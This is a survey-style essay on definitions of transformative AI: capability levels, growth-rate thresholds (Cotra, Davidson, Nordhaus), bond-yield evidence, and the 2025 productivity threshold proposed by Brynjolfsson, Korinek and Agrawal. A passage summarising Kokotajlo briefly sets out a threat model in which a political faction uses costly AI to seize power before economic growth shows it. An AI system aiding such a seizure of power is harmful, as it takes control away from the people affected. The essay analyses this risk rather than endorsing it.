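A warning also has to leave enough time to act. About a century passed between Newcomen's engine and the rapid growth of the nineteenth century, but the gap might be much shorter with AI. Testing for irreversibility would add a delay, and by the time anyone could confirm a narrow transformation, a larger one might already have begun. Early warning would have to come from what AI systems can do, or from changes that still look reversible.

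People may also fail to act on a warning. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Teams play governments and technology companies competing to build radically transformative AI. AI could become dramatically destabilising well before any team reached that level, yet the teams playing governments mostly reacted late. In some games they took strong action on safety early and then turned to other goals. AI became the deciding issue in an American presidential election in only a few games, and only near the end.

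The games can't show whether real AI development will come with warnings, because the designers built the warnings in. Players advance through four levels of technology in order, and the designers arranged for companies to race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted first. The three people who ran the games had also helped design them, and they had written records of only 17 of the 43 games. The games are better evidence of how people respond. In at least 25 of them, most players either worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Even so, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players usually showed little awareness that their early policies would shape their later choices.

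### How others have used the three levels

Few researchers seem to have taken up the full set of levels. Gruetzemacher has mainly used the third, radically transformative AI. When he and his colleagues explain their terms, they describe the middle and third levels but leave out narrowly transformative AI. In their game, "radically transformative AI" means the most advanced technology that players can build, which is either a general AI that pursues goals or a comprehensive set of AI services. The term has therefore become a label for a capability, although it was originally defined by effects. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also give farming and the steam engine as historical examples of the third level, without the earlier caution about crediting a single technology.

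*Components of strategic clarity*, a forum post about AI governance, uses some of the same vocabulary without the levels. It defines transformative AI as systems that change society's long-run course in an extreme and "practically irreversible" way, and its examples are possible existential risks and upheaval as great as the industrial revolution's. Its single high threshold makes it much closer to Karnofsky's sense than to the middle level. It also requires actual effects, while the three levels require only potential ones.

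*Spectrum of AI futures imaginaries by AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore* (Hautala and Heino, 2023) cites the article in its opening sentence for the general statement that AI "is considered transformative technology", which does not depend on any particular level. Hautala and Heino asked 35 people who worked on AI and robotics about the best, worst and most likely futures, the kind of foresight research for which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone intended their levels. They arranged the answers from best to worst, whereas the three levels sort futures by the size of the change, whether good or bad.

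BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, includes an audio version of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's paper in its course readings, with a summary of all three levels. But there is little sign that other researchers have used the levels to classify a range of AI technologies, or checked whether different people would classify the same technology the same way.

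## Definitions by rate of economic growth, 2020 to 2023

Placing a change on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels requires judging whether it is broad, extreme and hard to undo. From 2020, forecasters and economists tried to replace much of that judgment with a single number, the growth rate of the world economy. They started from Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution and asked how much that revolution had sped up growth.

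### From "comparable" to 30% a year

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Karnofsky's at Open Philanthropy, put the growth of world output at about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850. The world economy now grows by 2% or 3% a year, so a similar tenfold acceleration would raise growth to between 20% and 30%. At 30%, output doubles in about 2.6 years.

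The factor of ten depends on the dates compared. Maddison's averages, 0.22% before 1820 and 2.2% after, give the same factor, though both rates are about twice Cotra's. But the increase is only 4.5 times from Maddison's early rate to Cotra's later one, and 22 times from Cotra's early rate to Maddison's later one. For an economy growing at 3%, these two factors would put the threshold at about 14% or 66%.

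"Comparable" could also refer to the rise in living standards rather than the growth rate. Muehlhauser measured the industrial revolution by how much better off people became, and world output per person rose about thirtyfold between 1800 and 2000. AI that raised living standards as much could reasonably be called comparable, even if it never produced 30% growth.

| What has to match the industrial revolution | Threshold |
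|---|---|
| Growth rate rises tenfold | World output grows by 30% a year |
| Growth rate rises by two percentage points | World output grows by 5% a year |
| Output per person rises thirtyfold within 50 years | Output per person grows by 7% a year |
| Output per person rises thirtyfold, however long it takes | Growth of 2% a year is enough, after 172 years |

A definition based on living standards needs a time limit, because ordinary growth would eventually meet it without AI. The original thirtyfold rise, during industrialisation, took two centuries at an average of 1.7% a year. At 30% a year, the usual threshold, it would take 13 years.

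Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise Karnofsky's definition but add a condition that his wording does not include, that the transition happens over a much shorter period than the earlier revolutions did. They also doubt that 30% growth, or any other single indicator, marks a sharp boundary.

### Cotra's forecast

Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would speed up the world economy's growth tenfold, from 3% to 30%, if people used it "everywhere that it would be economically profitable". The software would still be transformative if governments banned it and growth stayed at 3%.

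Some shorter versions of the definition leave out this condition. In a report that Open Philanthropy published the following year, Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson summarised her definition as AI that drives world output to grow by about 20% to 30% a year. The banned software would not count under that wording. Cotra used a similar shorthand in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, where she said that transformative AI makes growth ten times faster.

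To forecast a date, Cotra estimated how much computation developers would need to train a transformative model and when they could afford it. She assumed that the model would perform about 10^16 operations for each second of thinking at human speed, ten times her central estimate for the brain. The training cost is then:

operations for training = operations per second × length of a trial in seconds × number of trials

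The number of trials rises with the size of the model. The length of a trial, which Cotra called the effective horizon, is roughly how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it acted well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one that learns to run a company might wait years. Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible. Her median estimate for training a model built like today's neural networks therefore ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations. By comparison, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the training of GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, at about 10^23.

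Cotra estimated when a certain kind of model would become affordable. None of these quantities is a growth rate, and the claim that such a model would speed up growth tenfold is a separate assumption. Astral Codex Ten calls the forecast a timeline for AGI, says its central date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and reports that Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040 by 2022. Someone judging the forecast could agree that AGI will arrive long before 2050 and still not expect 30% growth until 2050.

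### Davidson on explosive growth

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year and examined how likely it was by 2100.

Recent history seems to be evidence against a large acceleration in growth, since output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. Davidson looked at the past 10,000 years, over which the growth of world output has sped up greatly, and argued that one theory could explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed.

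For most of history, extra output supported more people, who came up with more ideas, which raised output again. If each doubling of output also doubles the growth rate, an economy that starts out growing at 3% a year doubles in about 17 years, then in about 8 and then in about 4, and its output becomes infinite after 33 years. But in the late nineteenth century, people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Extra output no longer led to more workers, so the acceleration stopped. AI could restart the acceleration, because people can use extra output to build more machines, which could do the work and produce new ideas.

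Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) built on the work of his colleague David Roodman, who had fitted a model to the long history of world output. The model's median projection had output reaching infinity in 2047. Infinite output is impossible, so the projection must fail at some point. Growth could become explosive before then, or falling birth rates may already have ended the historical pattern for good.

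Davidson's theory depends on AI being a very good substitute for people. The long acceleration of economic growth cannot show whether AI will be one, because human workers took part throughout.

### What growth models require

Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek surveyed the relevant models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, first circulated in 2020. They call AI transformative if it breaks either of two regularities of industrial economies: steady growth in output per person, and a stable share of income for workers. AI that left growth at 2% but halved workers' share would therefore qualify, although growth would be far below Cotra's or Davidson's threshold.

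Growth accounting connects the two regularities. If capital grows as fast as output, the equation rearranges to:

growth of output per person = growth of total factor productivity ÷ labour's share of income

With productivity growing by 1.2% a year and a labour share of 60%, output per person grows by 2% a year. If machines take over enough tasks to cut labour's share to 40%, the same productivity growth raises output per person by 3% a year. Labour's share would have to fall to 4% for growth to reach 30% in this way.

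Other models depend on how easily machines can replace workers as machines become plentiful. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers when machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers. It makes a great difference whether the elasticity is above or below one:

Elasticity of 2: Y = (0.4√K + 0.6√L)²

Elasticity of 0.5: Y = 1 ÷ (0.4/K + 0.6/L)

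In both cases, one unit of capital and one of labour initially produce one unit of output, and workers receive 60% of it. Suppose capital then grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, output rises to 21 times its old level. Labour's share falls to 13%, but wages still rise to 4.6 times their old level. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by only 66%, and no amount of capital can raise it by more than 67%, because the economy runs short of workers.

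*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) states the general rule that if the elasticity is below one, long-run growth needs technical progress that makes workers more productive. If it is above one, people can keep output growing just by accumulating machines.

Growth may continue forever and still be slow. In the example with an elasticity of 2, once capital is very plentiful, each unit yields about 0.16 units of output a year. If people invest a quarter of output, capital grows by 4% a year, minus whatever wears out. For 30% growth with the same investment rate and 5% wear, each unit of capital would have to yield 1.4 units of output a year.

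The main outcomes in the survey, and the conditions that produce them in simple models, are as follows:

| Outcome | What the models need |
|---|---|
| Growth rises to a faster, steady rate | Machines replace workers easily enough for capital to raise output without more workers |
| Growth keeps rising, but output is finite at every date | The same, and machines also keep getting more productive |
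| Output becomes infinite at a finite date | Better technology speeds up further progress by more than in proportion |
| Labour's share falls | Machines take over workers' tasks, or become plentiful while the elasticity is above one |

If machines do all the research, growth stays steady when a doubling of technology also doubles the amount of new technology they add each year. If the yearly addition more than doubles, growth speeds up so much that output in the equations becomes infinite by a certain date. If new ideas become hard enough to find, the yearly addition less than doubles and growth slows.

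*The Economics of p(doom)* points out that output cannot become infinite, though growth might still speed up greatly before physical limits stopped it. According to the literature review in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Davidson has since studied when automating AI research would produce explosive growth, and the conditions are hard to meet.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* was published in 2021 after several years as a working paper. Nordhaus used a growth model to work out what signs would appear before growth exploded if computers and other capital were on course to replace labour.

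Some of his tests concern production. If machines are good substitutes for workers and keep getting cheaper, capital's share of income should rise towards 100%, and the stock of capital should grow faster than output. Computers and software should make up a growing share of that stock. Productivity and wage growth should also speed up.

Another test is how much more computing people buy when its price falls. If the price halves and they buy two and a half times as much, their spending rises from 100 to 125, and the fast-improving part of the economy becomes more important. If they buy only one and a half times as much, spending falls to 75, and slower-moving industries increasingly determine overall growth.

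Nordhaus found a few of the expected signs of a singularity in American data, including a rising capital share of income, but productivity growth had not accelerated. He concluded that one was not near. A rising capital share is weak evidence alone because it can also come from higher rents or firms' greater power over prices. The tests are more useful together because few other things would make capital's share, productivity growth and wage growth all rise at once.

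His data predate today's AI systems, so his conclusion says little about them. But anyone can repeat the tests with new figures.

### Adding extinction

Growth models usually leave out catastrophe. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), Trammell and Korinek noted that better automation is always beneficial in such models. AI that killed everybody before growth accelerated would never meet a growth threshold.

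Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, defined transformative AI as AI that causes either explosive growth, if its goals fit human values, or human extinction, if they don't. They argued that the prospect of either outcome should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, a case they had first made in a forum post, *AGI and the EMH* (2023).

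Their reasoning starts from the Ramsey rule, a standard formula for the real interest rate:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, and ρ is how much people prefer consumption now to the same consumption a year later. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and g is 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If g is 30% instead, the rate is 31%. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer high interest to get a loan.

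The risk of extinction makes people more impatient, since money saved for next year is worthless to someone who won't be alive. A 2% chance of extinction each year adds about two percentage points to ρ, which raises the interest rate in the example from 3% to 5%.

The effect is much smaller if investors think transformative AI is possible but not certain. Suppose they see a 10% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 30% in ten years and stay there. With the same ρ and γ, the yield on a 30-year inflation-protected bond rises only from 3% to about 3.35%. A 10% chance of extinction within the 30 years has almost the same effect, because in both cases there is a 10% chance that the bond will be worth next to nothing to its owner. If the chance is 50%, the yield rises to 5.3%.

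In January 2023, Chow and colleagues argued from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. The arithmetic is evidence that investors did not see an even chance of transformative AI. It gives much less reason to rule out a 10% chance like Karnofsky's, because ordinary changes in the bond market can easily hide the third of a percentage point that such a chance would add to rates.

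Chow and colleagues also found that medium-term real interest rates tended to be higher in countries where people expected faster growth. Earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates, had found a weak or negative relationship.

This simple rule leaves out uncertainty. If investors think consumption in 30 years is equally likely to be ten times today's level or half of it, they expect it on average to rise more than fivefold. But an extra dollar would be so valuable in the poor future that, with a γ of 1 and impatience of 1%, the yearly interest rate is only 0.8%. Low rates can therefore coexist with a substantial chance of explosive growth if investors also see a substantial chance of a disaster they would survive. Chow and colleagues' extinction scenario would instead raise rates because nobody would be left to benefit from the savings.

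New products cause another problem. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". A person who gets ten times as much of the same food and clothing soon has little use for more, but one who can buy an extra decade of healthy life might want money in the future more than ever, and would save for it. In the formula, γ would then be lower than its past values suggest.

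### Bond yields around AI releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) define transformative AI as technology with a large and sustained impact on living standards, especially through consumption or existential risk, but they set no growth threshold. They looked at changes in interest rates around particular dates because the level of rates depends on much besides AI.

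In the July 2026 version of their paper, they examine 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If a release made explosive growth or extinction seem closer, the Ramsey rule implies that yields on US government bonds should have risen. Yields fell on average, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall seems to have started before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

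To test whether this result could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured how yields changed around them. For a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, a result as strong as theirs would arise by chance about 4% of the time, after allowing for the many bonds they tested. For a 30-day window, the figure was 13%. A second method, which kept the release dates but shifted the bond data in time, gave 8% and 15%. The evidence is suggestive, but weaker for the longer window.

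They also checked how forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, changed around each release. The median forecast date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group, which makes it less likely that unrelated news explains the pattern.

In their simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Alternatively, it lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an economy without scarcity, by 0.098 percentage points. Under the Ramsey rule, the first figure is half the second because they assume a γ of 2. Taken literally, these estimates mean that news of faster AI progress made investors expect either slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome.

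Other models avoid this odd conclusion. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) includes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. This can happen if the gains from AI go mainly to people who own shares. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may then expect to consume less, even though the economy as a whole is growing faster. Andrews and Farboodi also mention that wealthy households might save more of their gains, or that AI might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

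The type of release may also matter. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

Andrews and Farboodi accept that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. The results are evidence that investors take AI seriously enough for it to move the price of ordinary government debt, but they don't show how much growth investors expect. The results also weaken Chow and colleagues' inference from the low rates of 2023, because if good news about AI can push yields down, low yields are no longer clear evidence against transformative AI.

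### Free goods and new products

Official statistics count most goods and services at the price buyers pay. If a free AI tutor replaces a $40 lesson, measured output falls by $40, even if the pupil learns more. Statisticians also start tracking a new product's price only once it is on sale, so they miss most of the benefit of its becoming available.

Falling prices can also hide fast progress, because an industry's contribution to growth depends on its share of spending. If computing output doubles every year but its share of spending falls from 5% to 1%, its contribution to total growth drops from five percentage points to one. An economy could have a vast amount of computing and still grow slowly by this measure.

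But historical figures have the same faults. They hardly show what anaesthetics were worth to someone who needed an operation, or antibiotics to someone with pneumonia. Comparing two flawed growth rates may therefore be less misleading than using either rate alone.

Measurement errors would also have to be enormous to hide growth of 30% a year. Free goods are a more serious problem for lower thresholds, where half a percentage point of unmeasured growth could determine whether the threshold is met.

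### Bottlenecks

If AI can do nine hours of a ten-hour job instantly and for almost nothing, output per hour of human work can rise tenfold, but no further until somebody automates the last hour. Similarly, drug companies with perfect AI chemists would still have to wait for clinical trial results.

According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI that automates both ordinary production and research. The effect on growth depended on bottlenecks (essential tasks that stay slow), on how easily people could substitute one input for another, and on how research turns effort into ideas. Economists who doubt that growth will explode usually expect such a bottleneck.

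Bottlenecks may end explosive growth without preventing it. If the tenfold gain in the example happened across the economy over ten years, output would grow by about 26% a year and then slow down. Over forty years, the same gain would add only about 6% a year. Whether a bottleneck keeps growth below the threshold therefore depends on how quickly everything else changes. A definition of transformative AI based on a growth rate should also include how long the fast growth has to last.

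### Decisive change before growth

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that AI might eventually cause explosive growth but thought growth was the wrong measure to watch. He argued that people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe should care about the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. That point might come years before output speeds up.

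One reason is cost. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be worth the money to a political faction that wants to take power, but employers would never use it to replace ordinary workers. Speeding up the whole economy also takes time, because companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI secret instead of selling it, in which case its military effects would come first.

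Kokotajlo also gave a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output did not really start growing faster until around 1850. Someone tracking only output would have missed a change in world power that was already very hard to reverse.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post cited population figures that make this precedent less clear. World population grew by about 0.18% a year in the period before 1700, twice the earlier rate, and by 0.41% a year between 1700 and 1820, so some acceleration had begun well before 1850. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, since growth would probably speed up there first, but he thought most of his argument still applied.

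He described his view that the point of no return would come first as a strong opinion that he held lightly, and he accepted that explosive growth might come years earlier. His argument depends only on a fair chance that the two events happen far apart, and his examples make that plausible.

Cotra's definition partly avoids the objection, because software can qualify before it is widely used, and Kokotajlo preferred it to using the first year in which world output doubles. But the software must still be able to speed up growth tenfold. An AI that was brilliant at politics could already have decided who governed and still not qualify, if it was too expensive for most other work.

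## The productivity threshold adopted by economists, 2024 to 2026

No large economy has ever sustained growth of 30% a year, so reserving "transformative" for that rate leaves no word for the wide range of unusually fast growth below it. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal proposed a much lower threshold, based on growth in total factor productivity instead of output. They had started with Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution, and had returned to it by July 2026.

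### The 2024 draft

Brynjolfsson and two other economists discussed the subject with colleagues at a workshop in Asilomar, California, in March 2024, and drafted a research agenda later that year. In it, they adopted Karnofsky's comparison but added the condition of a much shorter period. They also listed seven groups of indicators for economists to watch.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Resources going into AI | Computing power, pay of AI staff, energy |
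| Technology | Test results for AI and robots, how easily machines can replace workers |
| Output | Productivity, growth, wages, employment |
| Financial markets | AI companies' share prices, electricity prices, interest rates |
| Industries | New AI industries, market concentration, bankruptcies |
| Income distribution | Workers' share of income, inequality |
| International economy | Prices of exports relative to imports, gaps in income between countries |

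Because they doubted that any one of these marks a sharp boundary, they thought economists would learn more by looking at them together.

These indicators would not all move at once. Companies buy computers and electricity before anyone knows how useful the resulting systems will be, and if the systems disappoint, wages and productivity may hardly change. Share prices reflect what investors expect, which may be wrong. Watching all seven groups gives a fuller picture than any one number, but the draft has no rule for weighing them against one another, so two economists could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether transformative AI had arrived.

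The draft also lists thresholds that others had proposed. One is an AI that can do everything a remote worker can. Another, from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, is an AI that can turn $10,000 into $1 million within a set time. Suleyman's test is easy to check but a poor sign of economic change, because a system could pass it by trading shares against less skilful investors, enriching its owner without increasing economic output.

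### The objection to counting tasks

Vinod Khosla's threshold is AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs, which would be 64% of all tasks if every job had the same number of tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues objected that people change what they do as machines take over their work. About three-quarters of American workers farmed in 1800, and fewer than 2% do now. Machines took over most of the ploughing, reaping and threshing, and the farmers' descendants found jobs in offices, hospitals and garages. Many of those jobs consist of tasks that nobody did in 1800.

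Aghion, Jones and Jones suggest viewing the past 150 years of economic progress as automation, first with steam and electricity and later with relays, transistors and semiconductors. If that is right, automation has already passed an 80% threshold once, while the economy grew at ordinary rates.

A task threshold therefore needs a time limit. If machines automated 80% of the tasks of 1800 over 200 years, they automated about 0.8% of the remaining tasks each year. To automate 80% of today's tasks in ten years, AI would have to automate about 15% of the remaining tasks each year, which would be a break with the past even though the final share is the same.

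A test based on a fixed list of tasks, such as Karnofsky's, which uses the work people did in 2016, leaves out what people do instead once those tasks are automated. Those new activities largely determine how much richer people become. Measuring productivity doesn't require a list, because it compares everything an economy produces with the capital and labour it uses.

### Three to five times the historical average

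The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American network of economists, issued the finished agenda, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, as a working paper in September 2025. It also lists a 2026 version in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. In the working paper, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) kept nine broad challenges for economists. The transition to the new economy, which in the draft was a theme running through the others, became a separate challenge. The list of questions grew from 16 in the draft to 21, according to the blogger himaginary (2025) in *転換的なAIの経済学のための研究計画*.

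According to the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the paper also defines transformative AI numerically, as AI that increases total factor productivity growth by at least three to five times the historical averages. The three economists say AI might do this by leading to radically new products or production methods, making thinking so plentiful that other inputs become the scarce ones, or creating new kinds of economic organisation.

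"At least three to five times" is an odd minimum because it leaves unclear whether four times the average qualifies. Jakob Nielsen (2025), an expert on software design who wrote about an NBER workshop on the subject that month, gave Brynjolfsson's threshold as at least five times. The simpler reading of Wladawsky-Berger's wording is a total of three to five times the average, but it could also mean adding that much to existing growth, for a total of four to six times.

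To see what this would do to living standards, suppose productivity normally grows by 1% a year and owners of capital receive a third of all income. Dividing productivity growth by labour's share of income then gives long-run growth in output per worker:

Normal growth: 1% ÷ 2/3 = 1.5% a year

Three times the normal productivity growth: 3% ÷ 2/3 = 4.5% a year

Five times: 5% ÷ 2/3 = 7.5% a year

Output per worker would double in about 16 years at the lower rate and 10 at the higher one, instead of the usual 47. South Korea has grown this fast, with output per person rising by about 7% a year for three decades from the 1960s. But it was investing heavily in factories and equipment, and adopting technology that richer countries already had. The richest countries would have to grow as fast without more advanced economies to copy.

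The exact value of capital's share matters little unless AI changes it. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses a climate model in which capital's share starts at 0.3 and rises towards an upper limit as AI advances. At 0.3, the threshold implies growth in output per worker of 4.3% to 7.1%. If AI raised capital's share to 0.6, the same productivity growth would imply growth in output per worker of 7.5% to 12.5%.

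### Which history to average

The result depends much more on which period the historical average covers. According to getAbstract's summary of an essay by Martin Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, American output per hour grew 1.5% a year from 2005 to 2022. This was about half the rate of 1948 to 1973 and of 1995 to 2005.

These are figures for labour productivity, of which total factor productivity is only one part. RAND, a research organisation, divides growth in output per hour into better-qualified workers, more capital per worker, and total factor productivity. If workers' skills stay the same and capital keeps pace with output, two-thirds of the growth in output per hour is total factor productivity, which gives these approximate thresholds:

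| American baseline | Output per hour | Total factor productivity | Threshold | Output per hour at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% a year | 1% | 3% to 5% | 4.5% to 7.5% |
| 1948–1973 or 1995–2005 | About 3% | About 2% | 6% to 10% | 9% to 15% |

An AI that raised total factor productivity growth to 5% a year would be transformative by the first baseline, because 5% is five times that average, but not by the second, because it is only two and a half times that one. Adjusting for workers' skills makes a smaller difference. If better education had improved the workforce by 0.3% a year in the first period, the baseline would fall to 0.8% and the threshold to between 2.4% and 4%.

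*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that productivity growth has slowed in most industrialised countries over the past several decades. An economist who uses only recent years as the baseline therefore sets a lower threshold. If average growth fell to 0.5%, a return to the American growth of the 1950s and 1960s, which was about four times as fast, would meet the threshold. Repeating past growth shouldn't meet a threshold meant to identify something without precedent in modern growth, so the definition needs a fixed baseline.

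The threshold is far above the growth in Brynjolfsson's own optimistic public bet on productivity. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes his bet with the economist Robert Gordon that output per hour in American private business outside farming would grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from 2020 to 2029. By the same conversion, 1.8% corresponds to total factor productivity growth of about 1.2%, so Brynjolfsson could win easily even if AI came nowhere near his threshold.

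### Whether the industrial revolution would have passed

The British industrial revolution does not meet the threshold if productivity has to grow at three times today's normal rate, or 3% a year. Economic historians such as Nicholas Crafts estimate that British total factor productivity grew by less than 1% a year until the 1830s. Britain was changing radically during those decades, but its most productive industries were still a small part of the economy.

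If the comparison is with Britain's own past, the industrial revolution may meet the threshold, but the test becomes too easy, because a large multiple of near-zero growth can still be a very small change. Suppose productivity had been growing by 0.1% a year. A rise to 0.3% would be three times the average, yet output per worker would then take about 150 years to double.

According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, long-run growth in output per person in the leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year. With a capital share of a third, that ceiling corresponds to total factor productivity growth of about 2%, twice the recent American rate. Measured against today's baseline, neither electricity nor the computer would therefore have been transformative in the 2025 sense, although electricity is the model for Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's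 middle level.

The threshold makes more sense as a measure of how quickly people become richer. World output per person has risen roughly tenfold since the early nineteenth century on Maddison's figures, and about thirtyfold on those Muehlhauser used. At 4.5% a year, output per worker would rise tenfold in 52 years and thirtyfold in 77. At 7.5%, those increases would take 32 and 47 years. AI that met the threshold for that long would produce a change comparable to the industrial revolution in much less time, as the 2024 draft required. But if the faster growth stopped after ten years, output per worker would have risen by only 55% to 106%, far short of a tenfold increase.

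### Fast growth with ordinary productivity

An economy could grow explosively and still not meet the productivity threshold. If labour's share of income fell to 4%, ordinary total factor productivity growth of 1.2% a year could produce 30% growth in output per worker. Growth accounting would attribute most of that growth to capital, because it would come from building more machines.

This causes a problem for one of the three routes that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe, in which AI makes thinking plentiful and so gives the economy a new supply of something like labour. If statisticians count the computers and software that do the thinking as capital, adding more of them increases inputs, and total factor productivity rises only if output grows faster than inputs. Replacing expensive workers with cheap machines raises productivity during the transition. After that, people can keep adding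 machines without raising productivity further.

*AI worsens climate change* avoids this problem by treating faster productivity growth and the automation of tasks as separate effects of AI. Someone defining transformative AI could do the same by accepting either fast productivity growth or fast output growth.

### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity may also fall before it rises, a pattern Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the productivity J-curve. As *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* explains, companies may have to invest heavily in organisation and other intangible assets before they can benefit from a general-purpose technology, and official statistics miss much of this investment at first.

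Suppose 100 people at a company produce goods worth 100 a year. The company starts using AI and moves ten of them to redesigning procedures and training colleagues. Output falls to 90 with the same number of employees, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten people are creating a better way of working, but nobody sells it, so it does not count as output. Five years later all 100 are making goods again, and with the new procedures they produce goods worth 115 a year.

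The company's productivity has risen 28% from the bottom of the dip, or about 5% a year for five years. That growth rate meets even the upper end of the threshold, although the company produces only 15% more than before the dip. Part of that 15% is a return on the earlier, unrecorded investment rather than a gain in efficiency.

An economist who measured productivity during the dip could therefore miss a transformative technology, and one who measured it only during the climb could mistake an ordinary technology for a transformative one. Averaging over the whole curve avoids both mistakes but requires years of data. Productivity growth of 3% a year for twenty years raises productivity by 81%, far more than firms could gain just by recovering from a dip.

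The J-curve can also be used to excuse weak productivity figures, which would appear both before a boom and if the technology never had much effect. Economists can look for more direct evidence that companies are investing in the change. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found in 2000 that information technology improved companies' performance through reorganisation, not through hardware alone. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) therefore treats AI investment, firms' use of AI and data centres' electricity consumption as conditions for a deeper change, not as proof of growth. If firms bought AI without reorganising, there would be no hidden investment to explain low productivity.

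Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects much smaller gains. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 1% over ten years. To meet the lower end of the threshold for a decade, AI would have to raise it about 22% above the level that normal growth would produce. Acemoglu based his estimate on the tasks that AI seemed likely to take over within those ten years. His estimate is therefore of little use for predicting the effects of much more capable systems, but it is a reasonable guide to how far the AI of the early 2020s was from the threshold.

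Sometimes the gain may never appear in the figures. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* describes an imaginary economy in which machines do everything and consumers gain a new product, yet measured output grows by 1.5% a year. The example excludes the usual problem with measuring new products, which is that statistics leave out how much more buyers would have been willing to pay. Measured growth can therefore be slow during an enormous change in production even when the prices and quantities are accurate.

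### How other economists used the term

In the month that the agenda came out, the same three economists held an NBER conference at Stanford on the economics of transformative AI. In their introduction to the resulting book, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek explain that they told authors to assume something like a "country of geniuses in a data center", rather than a rise in productivity growth. Dario Amodei, by then the head of the AI company Anthropic, used the phrase to mean millions of systems that match or surpass the brightest people in virtually every intellectual field, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

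This is a capability definition, and several of the book's sixteen studies show why such systems might not meet the productivity threshold, at least for some time. Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb model AI as a supply of geniuses on demand. Managers have organised their companies so that work rarely depends on solving unusual problems, so at first they have little use for the geniuses. Benjamin Jones argues that even unlimited intelligence would have to wait for physical experiments, regulators' approval and people's willingness to adopt inventions. Research may therefore speed up more if AI can do many research tasks fairly well than if it is superhuman at a few.

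In Pascual Restrepo's model of work after artificial general intelligence arrives, people's wages may fall towards the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, and workers' share of income approaches zero even if people still do some of the work. Total output could then grow explosively through the accumulation of computers, so the economy might still not meet the productivity threshold.

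Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton consider countries that buy AI from powerful foreign suppliers. Workers there can lose their jobs while the suppliers' high prices reduce what people can afford. AI can therefore leave the country worse off even as it makes production more efficient, and productivity figures alone would show an improvement.

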